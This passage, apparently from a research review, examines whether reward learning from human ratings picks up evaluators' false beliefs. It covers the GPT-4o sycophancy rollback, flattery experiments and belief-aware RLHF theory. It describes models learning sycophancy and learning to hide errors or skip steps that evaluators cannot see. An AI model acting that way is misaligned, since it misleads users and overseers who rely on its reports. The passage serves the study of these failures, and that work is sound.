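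These results depend on how the researchers simulated users. They show what training can do when some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI shopping assistants, whose satisfaction ratings rose along with their misleading statements.

### Ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

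Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Most of the company's other tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

This is good evidence that users can initially favour a model that its developer soon judges to be worse. It is weaker evidence about why users liked the model. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, or may discount the praise but still enjoy it. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of how accurate the answers were or what happened to people who acted on them. The update also combined several changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear.

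In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with users' false beliefs only if users later discover that they were wrong.

Models can also earn approval without creating any obvious false belief. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which a company trained chatbots to attract "Love" reactions from users, then compared three versions in a live product, with at least a million prompts each. Users left more of these reactions as training gave them more weight, but the most heavily trained version also started to end conversations unnecessarily. Users may just have been responding to a friendly goodbye.

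*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, provides the closest large-scale comparison of ratings with regret. The researchers used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Some carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for instance because Claude confirmed a dubious suspicion or scripted a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

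The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. But they were well below average where users had taken actions that didn't fit their own values, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. In a separate sample of unrated conversations, some people sent messages Claude had drafted, then complained that the words didn't sound like them.

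One would expect this pattern if users approve of bad answers until they discover the mistake. But the two groups of conversations also differed in other ways, and people with elaborate suspicions may simply enjoy hearing that they are right. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so someone who gave a thumbs-up, followed the advice and regretted it a week later would count as satisfied.

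The same study also tested one of Anthropic's standard reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers created 360 prompts that tempted a model to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Choosing from more responses neither substantially increased nor reduced the share of selected responses that encouraged unhealthy reliance on the AI. The bias in users' raw ratings therefore didn't carry over strongly to this reward model, though the model didn't correct it either. Picking the best of 32 responses is a much weaker form of optimisation than full reinforcement learning can be, so the test may miss problems that longer training would reveal.

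### Flattery

Experiments with real people can show more directly whether they prefer answers that mislead them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

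Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also became 25–62% more convinced they were in the right, depending on the experiment, and 10–28% less willing to repair the relationship. These experiments didn't train a model, but training on ratings like these would favour flattery.

There are signs both that participants were misled and that they just liked being told they were right. They often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when it had merely repeated their own view, so they were mistaken about where the advice came from. In one experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. But whether someone owes an apology is partly a moral question, and Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous situations for the live conversations, so there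 was often no clear fact for participants to get wrong.

The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. People also don't accept all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

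### Confident mistakes

Confidence is easier to test because researchers can check whether an answer is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which 210 people judged whether an AI had placed a puzzle piece correctly. Some read a plain message from the AI, others read a hedged one, and others could see the board for themselves:

| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
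|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Hedged message | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Visible board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who saw only the plain message accepted wrong moves almost as often as correct ones. Those who could see the board thought the AI was about as confident as the first group did, but accepted far fewer of its mistakes. A preference for confident language can't explain this difference, so the main problem was probably lack of information. However, the people who could see the board also rejected more of the correct moves.

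Hedging helped less when the researchers tied it to a measure of the AI's uncertainty, with participants accepting 50% of wrong moves and 60% of correct ones. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on incorrect suggestions.

Confidence doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI judged whether people were lying. When participants knew that the AI had low accuracy, their ratings differed from its judgments by an average of 6 points when it was undecided, 23 points when it was very confident that someone was telling the truth, and 40 points when it was very confident that someone was lying. Part of the increase from 6 points is probably arithmetic, because a more extreme judgment leaves more room to disagree.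 But the larger gap for accusations suggests that people are especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation, so a model trained on their approval wouldn't necessarily learn to sound certain about everything.

### How to tell false beliefs from liking

Comparing people who can see the board with people who can't is a good starting point for separating the two explanations. To study training, researchers could show outputs from before and after training to two groups of evaluators, chosen at random, and give only one group the relevant facts. If people simply like the new outputs more, approval should rise in both groups. If the outputs exploit a false belief, it should rise mainly among the uninformed:

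rise due to missing facts = rise among uninformed evaluators − rise among informed evaluators

Suppose training raises approval from 60% to 80% among uninformed evaluators, but only from 58% to 60% among informed ones. Then 18 of the 20 points depend on evaluators not knowing the facts. If approval among informed evaluators rose from 58% to 78% instead, none of the gain would depend on evaluators not knowing the facts. Researchers should also ask evaluators separately whether an answer is correct and whether they like it, since someone may enjoy a reassuring answer without believing it.

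Many of the facts needed to judge personal advice emerge only later. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation, at first to evaluate models and later, if the measures prove sound, to train them. Regret alone would be a noisy measure because good advice sometimes turns out badly, so researchers would need to assign different kinds of advice at random and compare how people fared on average.

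*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that makes it possible to compare immediate approval with later effects. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, and the researchers measured how helpful they found the AI and how satisfied they were with their social lives. The neutral AI provides the baseline that Cheng and colleagues lacked. But the study varied only how the AI behaved, so a participant who found flattery helpful might have been misled by it or might just have enjoyed it.

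## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

In the leaflet example, the mistaken supporter picks leaflet A 77% of the time because its expected value seems 1.2 higher. At least two other kinds of evaluator would make exactly the same choices:

| Evaluator | Believed chance of approval with A | Believed chance with B | Value of approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.8 | 0.2 | +2 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
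| Keen supporter | 0.4 | 0.1 | +4 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Opponent | 0.2 | 0.8 | −2 | −0.6 × −2 = 1.2 |

The opponent doesn't want the road and chooses leaflet A, hoping it will turn people against it. If A does harm the road's chances, the opponent is right to choose it, and both supporters would be better off with B. But a reward model would give A the same lead of 1.2 in all three cases.

Comparing more leaflets wouldn't help. The keen supporter's probabilities are half the supporter's and their value is double, so every leaflet has the same expected value for both of them. The opponent's beliefs mirror the supporter's. Where the supporter believes a probability p and has a value v, the opponent believes 1 − p and has a value −v. The opponent's expected value is therefore:

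(1 − p) × (−v) = pv − v

This is lower than the supporter's expected value, pv, by the same amount for every leaflet, so the difference between any two leaflets is unchanged.

The choices show that approval must be worth at least 1.2 or at most −1.2 to the evaluator, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. They also rule out a supporter who knows the truth. But they don't show whether the evaluator wants the road, which a developer has to know to decide which leaflet this person should get.

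### When an outcome's value depends on the circumstances

Decision theory has an older version of this problem. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that seemed to show how to infer people's probabilities from their choices. In it, a person chooses between acts, each of which leads to an outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the choices obey certain axioms, the person chooses as though maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities.

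But *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that those probabilities are unique only if each outcome is worth the same in every state. Without this assumption, one can raise the probability of a state and lower the values in it by the same factor, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The choices stay the same because they depend only on the product of probability and value.

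Suppose someone doesn't mind which side of a bet they take. The usual conclusion is that they give the event a probability of 1/2. Baccelli shows that 1/3 fits equally well, if outcomes are worth 1.5 times as much when the event happens and 0.75 times as much when it doesn't:

1/3 × 1.5 = 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2

This change multiplies all the values within a state by the same positive number, so it doesn't violate the two of Savage's axioms that might seem to exclude it. Those axioms require people to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and to prefer the same side of a bet whatever the prize.

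The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares two pieces of advice. In a hypothetical example, one AI response tells the user to back up their files, which helps only if the disk fails. The other explains how to speed up the computer, which helps only if the disk keeps working. One evaluator thinks the disk has a 10% chance of failing, and values the backup at 30 and the speed-up at 2. For this evaluator, the backup advice's expected value is higher by 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. Another evaluator thinks the chance of failure is 25%, but values the backup at only 12 and the speed-up at 2.4, so the difference in expected value is also 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.2.

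If the true chance is 10%, the first evaluator should back up their files, but the second would do 0.96 better with the speed-up. A developer who sees only that evaluators favour cautious answers can't tell whether they think harm is likely or think it would be terrible.

Savage's problem is milder than the leaflet problem in one respect. His theory includes acts that lead to the same outcome in every state, so choices between those acts show which outcomes the person prefers and would distinguish the opponent from a supporter.

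Baccelli also shows that choices can sometimes fix the probabilities, for instance when people can influence which state comes about. Different acts then have different probabilities, and a single rescaling has to fit all of them. With the supporter's beliefs about the two leaflets, suppose someone tries to multiply every probability of approval by a and every probability of rejection by b. For each leaflet, the new probabilities must still add up to 1:

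0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.2a + 0.8b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no other rescaling is possible. To use this method, researchers would have to vary what evaluators gain from approval and rejection, for example by adding side bets on the town's decision. Ordinary comparisons don't vary these gains. Baccelli's proof also assumes that influencing the outcome has no downside in itself and that an outcome's value in a given state doesn't depend on the act that led to it.

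Even if only one set of beliefs and values can be inferred from a person's choices, it might not be the set they actually hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that a person could satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have quite different beliefs and desires from the ones the theorem assigns to them.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

All these evaluators choose what they expect to be best, apart from some randomness. Real people also have habits and biases, and often plan badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about people's values without assuming anything about how they choose.

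They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

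The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. They find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
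- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these absurd explanations requires little more than a description of the behaviour. Every correct explanation has to generate that same behaviour, so a sensible one can't be much simpler than the absurd ones.

Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

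Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the explanation is complex, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If human brains contain something like goals and plans, describing those might be the shortest way to generate what people do. The argument about reversed values would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

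Another objection is that physicists can also invent absurd theories that fit all their data, and this doesn't stop them from doing physics. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. It does matter with preferences, because the supporter and the opponent make the same choices, but an AI system meant to help them should give them different leaflets.

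So the observer has to assume something. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some assumptions. One mild assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out someone who always picks the worst option, but not the opponent, who reasons well from different beliefs.

A developer has to assume something about evaluators' beliefs to rule out the opponent, and it is easy to choose a bad assumption. Suppose the developer assumes that evaluators know the facts. Leaflet A actually lowers the chance of approval by 0.6, so the developer would infer a value of 1.2 / −0.6 = −2 from the choices. That value is correct for the opponent, but the developer would also misclassify every mistaken supporter as an opponent.

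### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example with the same structure as the leaflet example. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing confidently, and Alice decides to stay in. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to lose to flatter him, because she is attracted to him, and conclude from his confidence that he has the winning cards. They note that in practice, one could tell which explanation is right by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand.

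Evaluators can be tested in a similar way. Researchers could ask them to choose between certain approval and certain rejection, which takes beliefs about the leaflets out of the comparison. Or they could tell evaluators the true effect of each leaflet and ask them to choose again. Either test separates the three evaluators:

| Evaluator | Chooses A at first | Chooses certain approval over certain rejection | Chooses A after learning the truth |
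|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 77% | 88% | 23% |
| Keen supporter | 77% | 98% | 8% |
| Opponent | 77% | 12% | 77% |

The truth reverses the supporters' choices and leaves the opponent's unchanged, because the opponent was right all along.

If the evaluators accept the new information, the change in their choices also shows what they believed before:

earlier belief gap = new belief gap × (earlier score difference / new score difference)

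This gives −0.6 × (1.2 / −1.2) = 0.6 for the supporter, −0.6 × (1.2 / −2.4) = 0.3 for the keen supporter, and −0.6 × (1.2 / 1.2) = −0.6 for the opponent. The sensitivity β in the choice formula cancels out as long as the information doesn't change it. Division then gives the value of approval, or β times that value if β is unknown.

Researchers may not always need to know exactly what people believe after receiving information. Lu (2019) shows in *Bayesian Identification* that choice frequencies under two levels of information can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent values, provided one level is strictly more informative than the other. If researchers know how the information relates to the true state, one level is enough. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes how this could help distinguish two kinds of discrimination. An employer who rejects applicants from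 some group may dislike the group or may believe that its members are less productive. Good information about each applicant should change the employer's decisions much more in the second case.

Information tests are harder to interpret when the choice doesn't change. The opponent keeps choosing leaflet A, but so does someone who doesn't believe the new facts, or who doesn't care about the road and just thinks A is better written. Researchers can tell these evaluators apart by also asking them how likely approval now seems and whether they want it.

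Baccelli notes that many economists refuse to use people's reports of their own beliefs, because their method allows only evidence from choices. AI developers have no reason to accept that restriction. They can ask evaluators for probabilities, although people may not report them accurately and the wording of the question matters. They may also have evidence other than the choices to support a model of what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues take this approach, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's result and working out how much one can learn about evaluators' values from their choices when their beliefs are already known.

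### Pooling different evaluators

Developers usually combine choices from many people, which creates another ambiguity. In a hypothetical town, everyone supports the road, but half the people have false beliefs about the leaflets and half know the truth. If those with false beliefs choose leaflet A 77% of the time and the rest choose it 23% of the time, A wins 50% of comparisons overall. A would also win 50% in a town where everyone knows the truth but half the people support the road and half oppose it.

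People in the first town disagree only about facts, while those in the second disagree only about values. If everyone learned the truth, A's share would fall to 23% in the first town and stay at 50% in the second. Some researchers propose training a separate reward model for each group of people who choose alike. This would work well in the second town, but in the first it would keep giving the mistaken supporters a leaflet that harms their cause.

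Pooled data are even harder to interpret when different people judge different responses. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of a system whose users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, get more technical answers and are more likely to prefer such answers. A reward model trained without information about who the experts are could wrongly predict that everyone who asks a specialised question prefers a technical answer.

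Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which developers can infer from past choices what people would choose in new comparisons. One is that no hidden characteristic affects both which responses people see and which they prefer. Randomly assigning prompts helps meet this condition. Another applies when developers adjust for a characteristic such as expertise. People at every level of expertise must then have some chance of seeing each kind of comparison.

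But meeting these conditions would only make the choice probabilities right. A perfectly randomised experiment could show that 77% of people choose leaflet A without showing why. To find out, researchers would have to assign the information at random too. Comparing experts with laypeople isn't a good substitute, because the two groups may differ in what they want as well as what they know.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also cite a finding that averaging over such hidden differences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. A widely shared false belief therefore affects the ranking in the same way as a widely shared value.

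### Are there stable values to find?

All these methods assume that evaluators have values that stay the same from one question to the next. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false. It draws on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If an evaluator has no stable value, modeling their beliefs more accurately cannot reveal one.

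Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers found three pairs in which both requests meant the same thing but were worded differently. The same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

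The researchers also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had rated identical text at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% of these reflected no real preference and that 32% reflected a preference made up on the spot. Since they had selected the cases for being inconsistent, these figures don't show how common such ratings are in the whole dataset. Ratings can also change without changing which of two responses someone prefers. For example, a person who rates two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next still prefers the first.

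Inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models.

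They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but usable preference. Their objection is therefore strongest for contested questions and for text that gives people little to care about. In those cases an information test could mislead, because the new facts might change what evaluators want as well as what they believe. Researchers could check for this by asking about certain outcomes before and after giving the information.

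Some unstable answers may also come from beliefs. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a preference constructed from surface wording. But the rater may have thought the second request was about routine engineering. If so, explaining how acting on the second request would affect the reactor should raise the second rating, without changing how much the rater cares about nuclear accidents.

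Consistency checks also miss stable false beliefs. The mistaken supporter would choose leaflet A at about the same rate next month, and probably also if someone reworded the question. A developer who kept only consistent evaluators would keep this one and record the choice as a genuine preference for the leaflet that harms the road.

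## What can be recovered when the evaluator's beliefs are known

A developer who knows what an evaluator believes can infer what the evaluator wants from the choice between the two leaflets. Leaflet A seems 1.2 better to the supporter, the keen supporter and the opponent alike. To find the value each of them places on approval, the developer divides 1.2 by how much that person thinks the leaflet changes the chance of approval. This gives 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 for the supporter, 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 for the keen supporter and 1.2 / −0.6 = −2 for the opponent.

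This doesn't work for someone who thinks the two leaflets are equally effective. The developer would have to divide zero by zero, so any value of approval fits. Lang and colleagues work out in general which values can't be recovered for this reason.

### What the choices fix

The belief matrix B is a table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Each row contains the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to the trajectories after seeing that observation. Multiplying B by G, the list of the trajectories' returns, gives the return that the evaluator expects for each observation.

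The paper's appendix works through a small case with two actions, which is easier to follow with a story attached. Suppose an assistant either damages a file, which is worth −1 to the evaluator, or repairs it, which is worth 2. The evaluator sees only a light that is supposed to turn red for damage and green for repair. The light is right two thirds of the time, and the evaluator trusts it to exactly that extent:

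| Observation | Probability of damage (−1) | Probability of repair (2) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Green light | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

With β = 1, the evaluator chooses green over red 73% of the time, so the developer can infer that green seems better to the evaluator by 1. Changing the light from red to green moves a third of the probability from damage to repair, so repair must be worth 3 more than damage, which is correct.

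In standard RLHF, the evaluator would compare the files themselves. Because the light is often wrong, the evaluator chooses a repaired file over a damaged one only 58% of the time, and the reward model scores repair only 0.31 higher than damage.

The choices can't show whether the two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, or 9 and 12. This doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

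A more serious problem arises when several trajectories look the same to the evaluator. Suppose two trajectories produce the same log, and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. If their returns are 4 and 6, the evaluator values the log at 5, as they would if the returns were 0 and 10. Changing the first pair to the second subtracts 4 from one return and adds 4 to the other, so the average stays the same. The kernel of B, or ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that average to zero for every observation, given the evaluator's beliefs.

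However, some of these changes may be impossible. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator attaches a reward to each state, and that a trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along the way, possibly with later rewards counting for less. The matrix Γ does this addition, and its image, im Γ, contains every list of returns that some set of state rewards could produce. The possible returns are restricted because the same state can occur in many trajectories, much as the same item can appear on many shopping receipts, where several totals together can be enough to work out a price that can't be worked out from any one of them.

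Theorem 5.2 combines the two sets. Another return function G̃ produces exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one, G, if and only if:

G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant and G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ, which is the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant.

The proof first assumes that G̃ and G give the same choice probabilities. The gaps between expected returns are then also the same, so B·G̃ and B·G can differ only by a constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so B leaves the constant unchanged, and G̃ − G − c is in ker B. This difference is also in im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant can all be written as sums of state rewards. Conversely, adding a member of ker B to G changes none of the evaluator's expected returns, so it can't change any choices.

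The theorem assumes that the developer also knows β, the sensitivity in the choice formula. A wrong value would multiply all the inferred returns by the same positive factor, which wouldn't change the best policy.

When a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its state rewards, the ambiguity can disappear even if trajectories look the same. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden states produce the same observation but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose the evaluator thinks the second state is 80% likely after a one-step delay, and thinks both states are equally likely after two steps. The evaluator's choices then reveal two different weighted averages of the same two rewards, which is enough to find both.

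The ambiguity also disappears in the NumPy example, where a quiet success and a skipped installation leave the same log. The developer can calculate the return from skipping by combining other trajectories, then use the evaluator's average for the silent log to find the return from a quiet success.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 11. But if the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the choices fit just as well with values of 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with errors shown. A system trained on those values would hide its errors, even though the developer had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

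### A test with simulated evaluators

Belief-aware training uses a known belief matrix B to change how the reward model predicts choices. For each of the two real trajectories, it averages the scores of all the trajectories that the evaluator considers possible, weighted by their probabilities in B. It then compares these averages instead of the real trajectories' scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the best fits are exactly the returns that Theorem 5.2 allows.

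Lang and colleagues tried this on the two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had set themselves. They gave the reward model the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, then calculated the best policy for the rewards it learned. They repeated the whole procedure ten times in each setting and always got the same policy:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
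|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to conceal a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to conceal a failure | Tries and shows errors | Stops after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean a quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean a quiet success | Installs with verbose logs | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

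Standard RLHF failed in all four settings, and belief-aware training found the best policy in three. The remaining ambiguity explains why belief-aware training failed in one of the CUDA settings. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore predicts only the two NumPy successes. They show that the method can work when the developer knows the beliefs exactly and the evaluator chooses exactly according to the formula, which no real evaluator does.

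A developer could easily mistake these successes for failures. Standard RLHF finds the policy that looks best to the evaluator, so any other policy can look at most equally good. In the CUDA setting with a 10% chance of success, the evaluator's average score falls from −2.5 to −4.4 when the assistant switches to the policy that is actually best for the evaluator. Comparing the two policies by the same evaluator's approval would therefore favour the one from standard RLHF.

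Belief-aware training can also do worse than standard RLHF. The paper's appendix describes a choice between three actions, two of which look the same to the evaluator. Suppose those two are each worth 1, and the third, which the evaluator can recognise, is worth 2. Standard RLHF gives all three actions their correct values, because averaging two equal values doesn't change them. It therefore chooses the third action.

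Belief-aware training requires only that the two similar actions have the right average value. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 5 and −3 fit as well as the true values of 1 and 1. A system that learned 5 and −3 would choose the action it valued at 5, even though both are worth 1. In a related example, the ambiguity is large enough that the system could assign the highest value to the worst of three actions.

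Details unrelated to the evaluator, such as the reward model's starting values, can affect which of the compatible returns a system learns. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that favour safe candidates, or that make the system act cautiously when several candidates fit. In the example with three actions, a cautious system would choose the third because its value is certain. But if the two similar actions were worth 3 each, the same system would still choose the third, while standard RLHF would correctly pick one of the others.

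### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In practice, a developer will never know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 says that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the ambiguity is zero. Suppose the developer uses a slightly wrong matrix, B + Δ, and infers the returns G̃ that come closest to reproducing the evaluator's true expected returns. If the size of Δ is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then:

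‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The double bars around a list of returns mean its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The size of Δ is the largest factor by which Δ can multiply that length. Q depends on the evaluator's true beliefs and on which returns are possible, but not on ρ, so halving the error in the beliefs halves the maximum error in the returns. The same limit applies to the estimated average return of every policy. If the assumed beliefs are accurate enough, the policy that seems best will be nearly as good as the best one.

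In the file example, the evaluator believes the light is right 67% of the time, but suppose the developer thinks the evaluator's figure is 75%. The developer would then assume that changing the light from red to green raises the evaluator's probability of repair from 25% to 75%, and would infer that repair is worth 1 / 0.5 = 2 more than damage. The true difference is 3, so the error is noticeable, but the developer would still rate repair well above damage.

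The theorem's own guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. The formula for Q is:

Q = XY × (12XY² + 1)

Y is the largest factor by which B can multiply the length of a possible list of returns, and X is 1 divided by the square of the smallest factor. In the file example these factors are 1 and 1/3, so Y = 1, X = 9 and Q = 981. The theorem then applies only if the developer misjudges the evaluator's trust in the light by less than about 1.4 percentage points. A misjudgment of half a percentage point gives ρ = 0.01 and an actual error of about 0.06 in the returns, but the theorem guarantees only that the error is below 22. The paper also gives a tighter formula for square, invertible matrices like this one, which lowers the limit to 0.4. The general theorem is useful for showing that the inferred returns approach the true ones as the assumed beliefs become more accurate, but much less useful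 for deciding how accurate those beliefs need to be.

The less informative an observation is, the more accurately the developer has to know how much the evaluator trusts it. Suppose the light is right only 55% of the time and the evaluator knows this. Green then seems better than red by only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A developer who thinks the evaluator trusts the light 51% of the time will divide 0.3 by 0.02 and conclude that repair is worth 15 more than damage. If the developer's estimate is 49% instead, the result is −15, which implies that the evaluator wants damaged files.

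Real data also contain a limited number of choices. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives an upper bound on the error in the learned rewards, with separate terms for too few comparisons, inaccurate beliefs, and the bias from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term, so a developer with a poor belief model will reach a point where more data barely helps.

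Zolnouri and Cayci study long sequences in which beliefs change with each new observation. The developer calculates these beliefs from a learned model of how the hidden situation develops. Errors could build up because each new belief starts from the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the expected error is at most 1 / (1 − α) times the limit on the error added in one step, provided α is below 1. Here α measures how much of an error can carry over from one step to the next. If α is 0.8, the expected error is at most five times the one-step limit.

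But their analysis assumes that people choose according to correct beliefs, calculated by the rules of probability from a true model of the situation. Only the developer's estimates of those beliefs are inaccurate, so the result doesn't cover someone like the mistaken supporter.

### Beliefs as strengths of features

The belief matrix B quickly becomes impractical. If an assistant takes ten steps and can do ten different things at each, B needs a column for each of ten billion possible trajectories. Lang and Forré avoid this by describing both the AI's behaviour and the evaluator's beliefs in terms of feature strengths. The return is the sum of the real strengths weighted by the evaluator's values, and the evaluator's rating is the sum of the believed strengths with the same weights.

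Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the real and believed feature strengths and has to find the evaluator's values. They prove that the ratings determine the return if the believed features span the real ones (Theorem 2.11). Spanning means that the real feature strengths of any possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the believed feature strengths for some observations. The same weighted sum of the ratings for those observations gives the trajectory's return. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the return. When the developer knows nothing about the values in advance, a model is complete only if the believed features span the real ones.

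One of their examples concerns an evaluator who reviews blocks of code written by an AI. Four features matter: whether the code has a security vulnerability, whether it has syntax errors, how simple it is and how valid it is. The table shows what the evaluator believes about four blocks, along with invented ratings:

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
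| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 4 shows that validity has a value of 3. Block 1 then gives a value of 1 − 3 = −2 for a syntax error, and block 2 gives 4 − 3 = 1 for simplicity. Block 3 is consistent with these values, since 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 0.

The ratings still don't determine the value the evaluator places on a vulnerability. The evaluator never thought that any of the blocks had one, so the ratings fit a value of −100 as well as they fit +100. A system that learned a positive value would add vulnerabilities on purpose.

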